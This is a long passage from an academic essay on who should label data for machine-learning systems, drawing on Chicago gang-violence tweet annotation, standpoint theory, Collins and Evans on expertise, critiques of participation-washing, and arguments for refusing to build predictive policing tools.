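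Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, uses Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam* to show how this might work. Its heroine, Blanche, is a Black domestic worker for a rich white family in North Carolina. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties their bins. When something puzzles her, she asks a friend who hears about white households from other people in the Black community. Her living depends on reading her employers' moods and motives, so she has had a lot of practice. She also has no reason to believe the family's account of itself. She is therefore better placed than the authorities to solve the murder.

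A novelist can make her heroine right, but Wylie also gives a real example from archaeology, where women began asking neglected questions about gender once they made up more than 20% of a generation of researchers. Nearly half of those at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. Wylie concludes that being in an unusual position can sometimes make people notice things, even if they have no political theory about it.

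But Wylie calls this position a "social location" and distinguishes it from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how people's positions, including your own, shape what they know. People have to achieve a standpoint through reflection and struggle, usually together, and don't get one automatically by being a woman, or Black, or poor. Milanovich (2025) supports this distinction in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, arguing that marginalised people grow up with the same distorted ideas as everyone else, so a critical thinker has to interpret their beliefs and can't just adopt them.

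Even a hard-won understanding has limits. Wylie draws on the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that oppression often keeps people from education and information. Workers in a Mexican export factory, for example, may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them but not why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia.

The two young men in Chicago began with a social location. Training alongside outsiders made their knowledge usable, but that knowledge did not yet amount to a standpoint in Wylie's sense, which would also include a critical understanding of why researchers or police officers read the same posts differently.

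### When nobody believes the person who knows

People may also know something important and not be taken seriously. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, and she describes two forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker too little because of prejudice. Tilton and Toole add that people who expect this often stop speaking. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that someone would need to understand their own experience or explain it to others.

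Both kinds of injustice could happen in labelling. A supervisor would do an annotator an injustice by throwing out his labels on the assumption that a former gang member must be unreliable. Losing a majority vote is not an injustice in itself. A set of categories can cause something like the second kind, as in Chicago, where an interpreter who recognised fear in a post had no label for it.

Epistemic injustice connects the argument from justice with the argument from knowledge, because the person who isn't believed is wronged and the project loses information. Even a team that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to correct the injustice, but only where the lost information affected the results.

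### Why advising and labelling are not enough

In 2016 the dating site Tinder responded to pressure from users by letting them display gender identities other than "man" and "woman". According to *Design Practices*, the settings that matched people still offered only those two. The company still decided what the new labels would do, even though users had pushed for the change.

Costanza-Chock thinks focus groups, invented user profiles and "a great deal of what passes for participatory design" stand in for people who have no real part in the decisions. They propose starting instead with what a community is already working on: "Don't start by building a new table; start by coming to the table." An annotator normally arrives after someone else has chosen the posts, written the categories and decided what the program is for. An adviser may arrive earlier, but can only make recommendations.

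Costanza-Chock also objects that participants often supply the raw material, while the designers and their institutions get the products, patents and credit. This can happen even when everyone means well. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock describes a project from their own course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students built a device to collect residents' views on the future of a Boston neighbourhood. The device worked for about half of a week-long exhibition. A month later, the students still hadn't sent the data to the community organisation they had made it for.

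A community can lead without doing all the technical work or approving every change. Costanza-Chock says that design teams should be led by marginalised users "and/or" formally accountable to them in other ways, and suggests written agreements on decisions and ownership, or a governing council drawn from the community. Costanza-Chock has also found that most participants are happier when a team asks for feedback at a few set points, perhaps three, than when it asks constantly. A hired annotator could fit into such an arrangement, as long as the people who decide what the annotator is asked are accountable to the community, and the community can decide against building the system at all.

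### What each argument leaves unproved

The argument from justice does not show that a community's labels will be better. Costanza-Chock acknowledges that an inclusive project may produce something useless and that a project with no participation may produce something people love. A community council could have complete control over a threat classifier and still mislabel much of its training data.

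One reply is that rights don't usually depend on performance. Citizens, for example, keep the vote even when they choose badly. Another is that which system is "better" depends on a value judgment. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to miss a threat or to flag a barbecue invitation, and the people who will suffer from either mistake have a good claim to decide. This second reply is stronger for setting a system's goals than for settling facts, such as whether a tweet quotes a Lil Durk song, because having a right to decide doesn't make an answer correct.

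The argument from knowledge has the opposite gap, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to the final say. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He asked "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), in response to the idea that economists should get extra votes because they know best.

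Some philosophers think that outsiders should defer to people with experience of marginalisation. Tilton and Toole discuss an example from two of these philosophers, in which a non-binary person says putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for gender-neutral toilets is harmful. On this view, a listener who isn't non-binary should accept the judgement even without hearing reasons. Tilton and Toole reply that a listener who does so won't be able to explain the problem to anyone else or recognise it in another form. They recommend giving such testimony special weight and then working to understand it.

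That seems right for labelling too. A student who copied an insider's label without understanding it would not know how to label the next tweet if it used different words. One of the Chicago students, by contrast, learned enough to interpret a coded warning that neither young man had seen. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people Black feminist ones. But if outsiders can learn what insiders know, the case for insider leadership is weaker, because a team could meet the argument from knowledge by training outsiders well and leaving them in charge.

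Defenders of community leadership can ask Estlund's question of the professionals too. Knowing how to train a classifier doesn't give an engineer authority over its purpose, either. Estlund also grants in *On Bosses* (2006) that the question can sometimes have a satisfactory answer, and the argument from justice provides one, which is that affected people should decide because they will carry the burdens. Together, the two arguments give affected people a claim to authority and provide some reason to expect that they will use it well.

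The two arguments may support choosing different people. In Chicago, the argument from knowledge favoured the former gang members who could explain the tweets. The argument from justice gives a stronger claim to the young people who wrote the tweets, whom a program might flag, and to anyone a missed warning would leave in danger. One of the two interpreters had just moved to a different community.

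## The argument that being affected is not the same as being an expert

A person can have a strong claim to a say in a decision and still know little about the technical questions behind it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) build a theory of expertise on this distinction. They accept that useful technical knowledge exists well outside the scientific professions, but worry that nobody has explained how far it extends, which leaves no grounds for consulting one member of the public rather than another.

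People who take this position would still listen to affected communities because they are affected, and would pay community members when they know something useful. But they expect those members to demonstrate that knowledge, and they would leave some final decisions to trained specialists or the wider public.

### Owning the sheep and knowing the sheep

Collins and Evans explain the distinction with the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose flocks picked up radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. They imagine that a group of London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend resort just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have gained much of the right to a say, but they still wouldn't know anything about sheep. A solicitor could defend their interests at a meeting but couldn't replace a farmer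 in judging how a flock would behave.

Collins and Evans avoid the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert. They call people like the farmers "experience-based experts", meaning small groups within the public who have a specialist skill but no certificate for it. Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. A person who has spent thousands of mornings lying in bed has no expertise in it, because anyone could do it just as well at the first attempt. In their theory, scientists count as ordinary citizens when they speak outside their specialism, so a Columbia computer scientist would have no special authority over the meaning of a Chicago tweet.

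On this theory, the public should sometimes be less involved. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel while the public watched, and the flask survived. That December two American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to make fires less likely, and viewers saw it burn. The flask looked safe and the fuel looked useless, but specialists pointed out that the train test had left out rails and wagon wheels that could have made the impact worse, and that the plane had crashed more severely than planned. Viewers who lived beside a railway line had a stake in the first test but no way of knowing what it had left out. They were entitled to object to trains carrying spent fuel near their homes, but they couldn't tell from the film how dangerous the trains were.

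Local knowledge can also be accurate but one-sided. Collins and Evans note that people living near a proposed quarry know exactly what it would damage, but may know little about who would benefit elsewhere. Similarly, if a classifier wrongly flags a teenager, he knows how the false alarm harmed him, but not how many real threats the classifier misses.

### Two kinds of expertise in the Chicago team

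Collins and Evans draw on their experience of studying scientists to distinguish two levels of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can analyse the work and discuss it knowledgeably with practitioners, but cannot do it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may reach this second level without ever running an experiment.

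The distinction fits Chicago fairly well. The two young men had contributory expertise in reading posts for danger, because they had done it to get around safely. The social work students started with none but acquired interactional expertise during training, and the student who worked out an unfamiliar warning about going out unarmed was close to contributory expertise. In social work the positions were reversed. Frey and colleagues say that the students had "their own expertise" in finding themes across many posts and judging what mattered for mental health and violence prevention.

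According to Collins and Evans, two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them learns to understand the other. The young men therefore didn't need to learn how a classifier works. But the group that understands both sides is then responsible for combining the knowledge, and the other group may be unable to tell whether that group has done it properly. Collins and Evans recommend giving the other group a representative who understands the specialists. For the Cumbrian farmers, this might have been a Greenpeace scientist.

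In Chicago, the social worker who trained the young men and the students who used their explanations were all part of the research team. An independent representative could have objected when the team put posts by frightened people about watching their backs in the same category as threats. The young men could explain what such a post meant, but they would have needed to know how the program used the category to see why the decision mattered.

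### What the sheep farmers knew

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* traces their mistake to studies of clay soils, which lock caesium away. Plants in the acid peat of the hills kept taking up the caesium, which the sheep then ate.

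Wynne's interviews with farmers showed that the scientists had also ignored people who could have helped them. In one experiment, the scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in on the treated plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Experts also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there was so little of this grass that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

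The farmers clearly knew things that the specialists needed. But as Collins and Evans stress, the farmers were a small group with an unusual skill, so the case doesn't show that the public in general has expertise. Collins and Evans also credit them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, which seems too generous. Wynne reports little or no monitoring of caesium on the high hills before Chernobyl, and without measurements, years of handling sheep could not have taught anyone what an invisible contaminant was doing there.

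Many farmers blamed the caesium on the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, formerly called Windscale. Scientists replied that the ratio between two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it had come from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a fire at Windscale in 1957. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but they doubted it mainly because they remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire. Collins and Evans call this kind of judgement "discrimination", the ability to assess the people making a claim without being able to test the claim itself. It gave the farmers good reason to demand measurements, but they couldn't use it to work out how much caesium had come from each source.

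The restrictions lasted 26 years. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes how relations improved as farmers helped monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. In 1997 scientists asked farmers and other groups about alternatives to the controls, such as giving lambs clean feed or dosing sheep with a compound that reduces caesium uptake. Farmers or other groups rejected many of these, sometimes because the measures would harm upland lamb's organic image.

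A later risk assessment estimated that, without any restrictions, even people with relatively high exposure from eating the lamb would receive less than 0.09 millisieverts of radiation a year on average, compared with the usual reference level of 1. The government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, after consulting the public. Farmers could say which controls would work on a hill farm, but specialists had to calculate the dose. The people who would eat the lamb also had a claim to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable, even if they knew nothing about sheep or caesium.

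### What the AIDS activists learned

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how American AIDS activists became credible participants in medical research and changed the way researchers worked. Joubert's encyclopedia article about the study, also titled *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, explains that the activists began in the 1980s, when no treatment for the disease existed, and helped reform government-run clinical trials. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that the drug AZT, approved in early 1987, helped start conflicts that fundamentally changed how the US drug regulator operates.

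Collins and Evans emphasise that researchers let the activists into their discussions only after the activists had learned the language of the science. Living with AIDS, or among people dying of it, gave them an urgent reason to learn how trials worked, but didn't teach them this. The case is strong evidence that people without medical degrees can become competent enough to change research, but weaker evidence that being affected makes someone competent.

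Collins and Evans mention the objection that scientists accepted the activists only once they had adopted a scientist's manner, and perhaps a scientist's opinions. If so, the activists who best learned the scientists' language may have been less typical of the patients they spoke for.

### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that this problem affects any practice of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. A journalist called Helen once offered Táíwò a story she had been planning, because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but was also a university professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood Helen had in mind. Táíwò writes that someone who had grown up there would probably never have been on the phone with her.

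A long process of selection had brought the two into conversation. American immigration law had favoured skilled workers such as Táíwò's parents, whose advantages helped Táíwò into advanced school classes and then university. Each step made Táíwò less like poor Black Americans but more likely to receive offers meant to help them. Táíwò calls it "elite capture" when a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. Deference can make this worse even when everyone means well, because it gives more influence to people who have already passed through the selection.

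Suppose a company asks its only Black engineer to decide what slang from a Chicago neighbourhood means, although she grew up in a wealthy suburb of Boston. The company can say that it consulted a Black expert. She has to speak for people she has never met, and if her labels are wrong, her colleagues can tell themselves that they listened. Táíwò thinks deference gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility in this way, and leaves people who have suffered to carry alone a burden that everyone should share.

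Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much. Táíwò accepts that people can learn from painful experiences through deliberate effort, but thinks such experiences are at least as likely to damage them: "oppression is not a prep school." A former gang member may have learned to read threats accurately, but he may also have learned to see them where there are none.

This argument is much stronger against deferring to someone because of their identity than against deferring to someone who has shown that they know the answer. Táíwò grants that the person being deferred to may well know more than everyone else in the room, but thinks people should ask why other people didn't get in.

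Táíwò's alternative is for affected people and specialists to investigate together, as they did in Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water source in 2014, residents noticed their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists, handed out sampling kits to neighbours and proved the report wrong. They needed a laboratory to measure the lead, but they would have kept drinking it if they had trusted the official specialists.

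### When everyone is an expert

The Design Justice Network's sixth principle is that everyone is an expert based on their own lived experience. That is a good reason to treat people with respect, but it doesn't help a team decide whom to hire. A Chicago grandmother, a local police officer and a former gang member all have lived experience of violence in the same streets. If all three are experts, calling one of them a "domain expert" doesn't distinguish that person from the other two.

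Everyone is extremely skilled at speaking their language and understanding their own society. Collins and Evans argue that if these skills counted as "expertise", the word could no longer help anyone decide who should contribute to a technical decision, so they restrict it to specialist abilities.

Supporters of design justice could answer that the principle is about who deserves a place in the process and doesn't settle whose answer to accept on a particular question. This reading is reasonable, since the same sentence includes the claim that everyone has something to contribute. A team would then have to ask what each person is an expert on. The former gang member may know who DMoney was, and the grandmother may know how a false accusation affects a family. A Lil Durk fan in Ohio could have identified the song lyric without any experience of Chicago.

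It is harder to say how people should demonstrate what they know. In the sciences, Collins and Evans start from the "core-set", the small group of researchers who work directly on a disputed question. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised this starting point, and it is hard to apply to tweets. A recognised group of physicists might eventually settle a dispute about gravitational waves, but no such group exists for deciding whether a boast about a dead rival is a threat.

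A test written by professionals could also exclude the people it was meant to find. The Cumbrian farmers had learned their craft by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so they had no document to show the scientists. The young men in Chicago would probably have done badly in an interview about their expertise, since at first they didn't think they had any. It is fairer to let people try the task before judging what they know, and to check their answers where the facts can be established, as with the source of a lyric or the date of a death.

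### Letting insiders and outsiders correct each other

Defenders of standpoint theory can accept much of this. Tilton says the theory is persistently misunderstood as giving marginalised people better knowledge automatically. Tilton and Toole agree with Táíwò that habitual deference is a mistake, but they don't reject all deference. Most people accept what climate scientists say because they lack the time to study the subject, although they could learn it in principle. Tilton and Toole contrast this practical deference with "pure" deference, in which the listener supposedly can never come to know the truth.

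A student labelling 100 tweets a week has a good practical reason to accept an insider's explanation of a nickname, though she has no reason to think she could never understand it herself. Tilton and Toole therefore ask for inclusion, meaning that people who have been left out should take a continuing part in an inquiry and be able to change its direction, which requires more than paying them to answer questions.

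Frey and colleagues take a position between community leadership and professional control. They treat the young men and the students as experts in different things, and their procedure let each group make up for some of what the other lacked. The young men's readings exposed the students' mistakes. Working with outsiders showed the young men what their explanations had left out, and the students could then apply those explanations to far more tweets than two people could label.

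The knowledge also needed constant updating. Frey and colleagues say that conflicts between gangs shifted all the time, so students could not learn about the neighbourhood once and then work alone. Insiders' knowledge goes out of date too, particularly when they have left their gang and moved away, as one of the young men had.

In practice, correction went mostly from the young men to the students. The lab judged the students' practice work against the young men's interpretations, although those could be mistaken too. Frey and colleagues describe no step that invited a student to challenge an interpreter. If an interpreter believed that a man named in a tweet was dead, and a student found evidence that he was alive, the label should have changed. Mutual correction would require a way to raise such evidence and a rule that the better evidence decides the label, whoever presents it.

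This works for questions of fact, but neither group's skill could settle who should receive the program's alerts. Frey and colleagues decided not to give their data and methods to the police, citing evidence that police surveillance and stop-and-frisk lead to disproportionate contact and imprisonment for people of colour. They also feared losing the trust of community organisations. Those are serious reasons, but Collins and Evans would class the decision as partly political, and they suggest that surveys or votes can represent people's interests. A citywide vote might well have sent the alerts to the police, against the wishes of the young people whose posts the program analysed. Design justice would give those young people more say than other voters because they would bear more of the consequences. Collins and Evans's theory can separate this claim to more say from a claim to expertise,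 but it doesn't specify how much extra weight, if any, the claim should carry.

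## The argument that participation can leave power where it was

The researchers on the Chicago team chose to keep its data from the police. Most supporters of design justice would approve of that choice, but the two young men had no formal power to stop the researchers from choosing differently. For this reason, some critics who share the aims of design justice object to participation as organisations practise it. They think it often gives people a task or a hearing but leaves the decisions with whoever made them before.

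### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues describe three forms of participation in machine learning. In participation as work, people supply or improve a system's data. Anyone who has sorted photographs to pass a reCAPTCHA test has done this, unpaid and perhaps unknowingly. In participation as consultation, people give their views on a few occasions, for example at a workshop about a new building. Some cities require such workshops before approving a project, so planners may hold one to get the permit and then ignore what residents say.

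Participation as justice means a long partnership built on trust and mutual benefit. Sloane and colleagues include design justice in this category, along with organised resistance by people a technology might harm, such as members of a residents' association in Brooklyn.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the term "participation-washing" to annotation when a show of inclusion hides cheap or free labelling. A company that pays people to label photographs would be participation-washing if it announced that the labellers' communities had shaped the product, but not if it called the work piecework, however low the pay.

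Sloane and colleagues also see a conflict between partnership and scale. Software is profitable largely because a company can sell the same product in new places without its costs rising in proportion, but trust between designers and one neighbourhood doesn't carry over to other places so easily. Suppose a company developed a threat classifier with young people in Chicago and then sold it in New York, where the purple devil emoji means something else. It could pay for a second partnership, or it could advertise a "community-designed" product to New Yorkers who had no part in designing it and would have to correct its errors or live with them.

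They conclude that design justice in a corporate setting is almost "an oxymoron". Their argument that partnership costs more with each new place doesn't quite show this, and they themselves recommend that companies budget for partnership.

The Chicago project was mainly participation as work, under much better conditions than usual. The young men agreed to the job, received training and had an employer. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent and pay as a minimum. The first pair's phone calls with the research team added some consultation. The project stayed in one place and had no product to sell. But the researchers set its purpose, so it falls short of participation as justice. The monthly advisory board in SAFELab's later guidelines would come closer.

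### Who gains from taking part

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) classifies participation by its purpose. Six of its seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind and the seventh was a DeepMind intern, so doubts about participation exist inside the industry too.

| Purpose | What participants usually do | What they usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the algorithm | Label, enter or clean data | The goal and the later use |
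| Improve the design process | Join surveys, focus groups or design sessions | Whether the product should exist |
| Explore together | Set the agenda around their community's needs | Nothing is off limits in principle |

Birhane and colleagues cite the Chicago project under the first purpose, which fits the young men's job better than it fits the project's aim of preventing violence. They accept that labels from people who know a subject can improve a model and may benefit those people's community. But an annotator affects only one component, and improving that component can make a harmful system do more damage. For example, a more accurate image-recognition program is worse for refugees if a government uses it to target them.

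A community can do work much like ordinary annotation and still control how the data is used. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers. They then refused to give the data to companies, and insisted that Māori people build any tools made from it and be the main beneficiaries.

People who control a project may not control who profits from it if its results are open to everyone. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, a volunteer network working on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced tests for translating English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with far more computing power could still take the shared data and make most of the money from it.

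### The warning from international development

Aid agencies had this argument two decades earlier. After the Second World War, Western experts planned most large development projects, and their critics demanded a say for local people. By the end of the century, agencies routinely asked for "local knowledge". *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001) collected essays by development specialists who thought this practice had often made unjust power look legitimate.

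Christens and Speer (2006), in *Tyranny/Transformation*, set out the three kinds of tyranny that the book describes. In the first, agencies and funders keep control while talking about participation. In the second, public meetings can strengthen local inequalities, because people with little power take a risk when they speak up. In the third, participation becomes so fashionable that nobody considers whether another method would work better.

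Some of the essays also describe villagers who learn what planners will fund and then ask for it, which the planners report as the community's own priority. Annotators could easily do something similar. A young man who hopes for more work next month has a reason to offer interpretations that fit the researchers' categories, and the researchers may take his cooperation as a sign that the categories are right.

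Sheely (2015) tested part of this criticism in a randomised experiment in Kenya. In the treatment group, an environmental organisation mobilised people to attend a local government planning meeting. Attendance rose substantially, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that citizens requested or the ones the organisation preferred. This is good evidence that participation can increase without giving citizens more influence, though it comes from one kind of institution.

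Participation has had better results elsewhere. *Localizing Development*, a World Bank review led by Mansuri and Rao, covered almost 500 studies. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on development, participation that governments or donors set up works best when a responsive state supports it. A data project might likewise need someone with power who has to answer the participants. The two young men in Chicago had nobody like that outside the research team.

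### The argument for refusing to build

Even a responsive organisation may be willing to discuss only how to improve a system, rather than whether to use it. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a spoof research paper that makes fun of this limit. In it, a company grinds up lonely old people for food. An audit finds that the company's algorithm is unfair, since it selects 44.6% of white men who aren't trans but only 3.2% of white trans women. The company adds data on 3,000 more people, and the rate for white trans women rises to 46.3%. It also collects feedback from victims and their relatives, and gives each victim ten seconds to object before a drone takes them away.

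Each of these changes is an improvement by the paper's mock standards, and the feedback helps the company explain itself, but nobody with any influence asks whether the company should be killing people.

The argument for refusal concerns systems whose purpose is wrong, so greater accuracy or fairness can't make them acceptable. Inviting affected people to improve such a system takes its existence for granted. If they accept, their work may make it more effective, and its owner can tell opponents that the community helped design it. On this argument, affected people should decline and try to stop the system.

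The first step is a moral judgement, but whether participation makes a system harder to oppose is a factual question. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, suggest how it could. Officials record participation as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports, which can accommodate a request for clearer signs but not a demand to abandon the project. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and argue that it can occur even when officials act in good faith.

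The study examined 22 documents about three American cases. It found that Detroit's participation process on police surveillance was fully documented but changed nothing. After years of organising against facial recognition there, the activist Tawana Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland partly avoided this outcome with a law giving the community a say over police surveillance technology, but the law had an exception for urgent circumstances that its own organisers saw as a loophole. The documents are good evidence of what officials did with objections on paper, but they can't show whether Detroit's opponents of surveillance would have won if they had not taken part.

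### Predicting who is in a gang

Gang prediction is a harder test than the spoof because gang violence kills people and a good warning could save lives. Researchers at Wright State University in Ohio built a program to identify gang members from their tweets and reported 77% accuracy. According to Motherboard, its signals included tough talk, certain emojis, the word "RIP" and links to rap music.

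That accuracy would be far too low for picking individuals out of a large population. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 users are gang members, and the program is right 77% of the time about members and non-members alike. It would flag about 8 members and 228 non-members.

Desmond Patton, who led the Chicago work, told Motherboard that people who live near gangs may talk tough online to stay safe, and that researchers should think less about labelling people and more about what shapes their behaviour. The Ohio team had cited a paper led by Patton to support its use of rap as a signal, but Motherboard found that the paper did not claim rap fans are more likely to be in a gang. The team had also left out local slang because it changes too quickly. The Chicago researchers had faced the same problem and hired people who knew the slang.

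*Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information* (2018) describes a second program, a neural network that estimates whether a violent crime is gang-related even when parts of the police report are missing. It was trained on Los Angeles police data from 2014 to 2016 and did better than the standard classifiers it was compared with. Gizmodo reported that a gang classification can lead to a longer sentence, extra charges and bans on entering certain areas or meeting certain people.

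The computer scientist Christo Wilson pointed out that if the police had applied the gang label wrongly, the program would reproduce their mistakes. When the team presented the work at a conference, someone asked what would happen to people it mislabelled. The *Science* article *Artificial intelligence could identify gang crimes* (Hutson, 2018) reports that the presenter, Hau Chan, couldn't be sure how anyone would use the tool and said, "I'm just an engineer." Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer in the audience, walked out. Lemoine later said he had no settled view on whether people should build tools for the police, but that those who do must consider how the tools will be used.

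A team could answer Wilson's objection by hiring former gang members to correct the police labels, and Lemoine's by publishing a policy on use. Other critics would reject the system even then. Popular Mechanics reported that a group of mathematicians, including Tarik Aougab of Haverford College, had urged colleagues to stop all work on predictive policing because it was too easy to create a "scientific" veneer for racism. iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped* reports a 2020 statement by the Coalition for Critical Technology that no system could predict or identify "criminality" without racial bias.

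On this view, former gang members who corrected the labels could make matters worse. A defendant could dispute a label by saying that the police don't understand the neighbourhood. A prosecutor could then reply that people from the neighbourhood had checked the data, even if those people had never seen this defendant's case.

But police already classify crimes by hand, and better labels might clear someone whom an officer had wrongly linked to a gang. The Chicago classifier was also meant to anticipate retaliation, one reason police want to know whether a crime is gang-related. The argument for refusal is therefore much stronger when a program marks people as gang members and exposes them to punishment than when it alerts an outreach worker to a dangerous quarrel. A promise about who will receive the alerts matters a great deal, as does the participants' power to enforce it.

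### Replies to the critics

Some development scholars answered Cooke and Kothari by claiming less for participation. Christens and Speer report that contributors to a later collection, edited by Hickey and Mohan, accepted that many projects would not transform anyone's position but thought even these might be better than development without participation. The Chicago project gives this reply some support, because the young men stopped the team from labelling song lyrics as aggression even though they lacked control over the system. Their work was worthwhile if the alternative is the same system with worse labels.

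The alternative might also be to have no system, but people who expect someone to build one anyway doubt that refusal can prevent it. In 2020, after public protest, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would happen. The police chief blamed the budget and had earlier rejected the charge of bias, according to the Los Angeles Times. The headline of *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (Bhuiyan, 2021) adds that a new effort "shares many of their flaws". *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) describes companies that still sell police software that identifies possible suspects.

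Critics don't have to help with the design. NACDL (2024), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Justice Department that police must not use data-driven policing tools, but also recommended ways to reduce the harm because police were already using them. *Participatory AI* (2025) treats resistance as a complement to participation, needed where participation is missing, co-opted or too weak.

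Refusal can also deprive a community of a tool it wants. Māori speakers wanted language technology, which a general boycott would have denied them. Their case still fits the critics' argument well, because they could refuse to work with companies while pursuing their own project. It is harder to say what "the community" wants from a gang classifier, because a mother may fear a shooting while a teenager on the same street fears a false accusation.

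People can refuse some tools on their own. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes an AI business-planning tool whose users could decline data collection, and 18 of the 48 didn't opt in. A teenager whose public tweets end up in a training set has no such choice, so refusing usually means organising with others to stop the project.

### What evidence could change their minds

Critics of participation-washing should be impressed when participants change something the organisation wanted to keep, especially if they stop the project. Satisfied participants or more accurate labels wouldn't answer the objection that power stayed where it was. Birhane and colleagues suggest asking of any project, among other things, whether participants can challenge the tool's existence. A team could give participants that power in a written agreement before hiring anyone.

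The case for limited participation would be weaker if the Kenyan result kept recurring, with more people taking part but decisions staying the same. It would also be weaker if consulted communities found it harder to get a system withdrawn than communities that had refused to take part. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and it would be difficult because organisations may consult most where they expect the most opposition.

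Single cases don't settle whether participation leaves power where it was. Amsterdam sought advice on an algorithm for checking welfare applications from a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, as openresearch.amsterdam records, and tested it from April to August 2023. The city later abandoned the algorithm, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city could still stop the system after consulting the council, but the sequence of events doesn't show that the council's advice was the reason it did.

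Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, provide wider evidence that systems can be stopped. In a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, they found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system, 77 of them after deployment. Feedback from outside groups such as affected people, campaigners and journalists played a part in about half. They left out many other cases because the system had come back, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed, which suggests that opponents have to keep watching after they win. The database mostly covers systems that caused a public dispute, so it can't show how often refusal works.

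Supporters of refusal could accept evidence about some systems and not others. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) quotes the view that systems which predict individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them are "presumptively illegitimate". A developer could still rebut that presumption. For a gang classifier, that would mean showing that it predicts violence and not just police labels, that its alerts prevent harm, and that people it wrongly flags can get the mistake corrected. None of this would persuade someone who thinks the state should never punish people on the basis of predicted gang membership, because that objection doesn't depend on how well the classifier works.

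## Whether community members label data differently, and whether their labels are better

If the argument from knowledge is right, community members should label the same posts differently from outsiders, and their labels should be better. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) tested whether the labels differ, using Chicago data, in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*. Two community members and two social work students labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images, from 173 users, for aggression, loss and substance use.

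A violence-prevention organisation picked the community members because they knew the local language and gang activity and used Twitter. One was a man in his early twenties, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who was an outreach worker for the organisation. They were not the two young men who had interpreted tweets in the earlier study, and Patton and colleagues don't describe either as a former gang member. The students were both women in their early twenties, one African American and one white.

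### About 350 disputed tweets

| Share of tweets given each label | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Community member 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community member 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Correlation between the two pairs | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical labels, and 0 would mean no relationship. The pairs largely agreed about loss and substance use, but the community members saw aggression several times as often as the students did.

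All four people labelled 1,849 of the tweets. The pairs disagreed about aggression on 19% of these, or about 350. The community side alone saw aggression in about 330 of the disputed tweets (95%), and the students alone saw it in fewer than 20. The published percentages imply that the community side also flagged about 105 of the roughly 125 tweets that at least one student had flagged.

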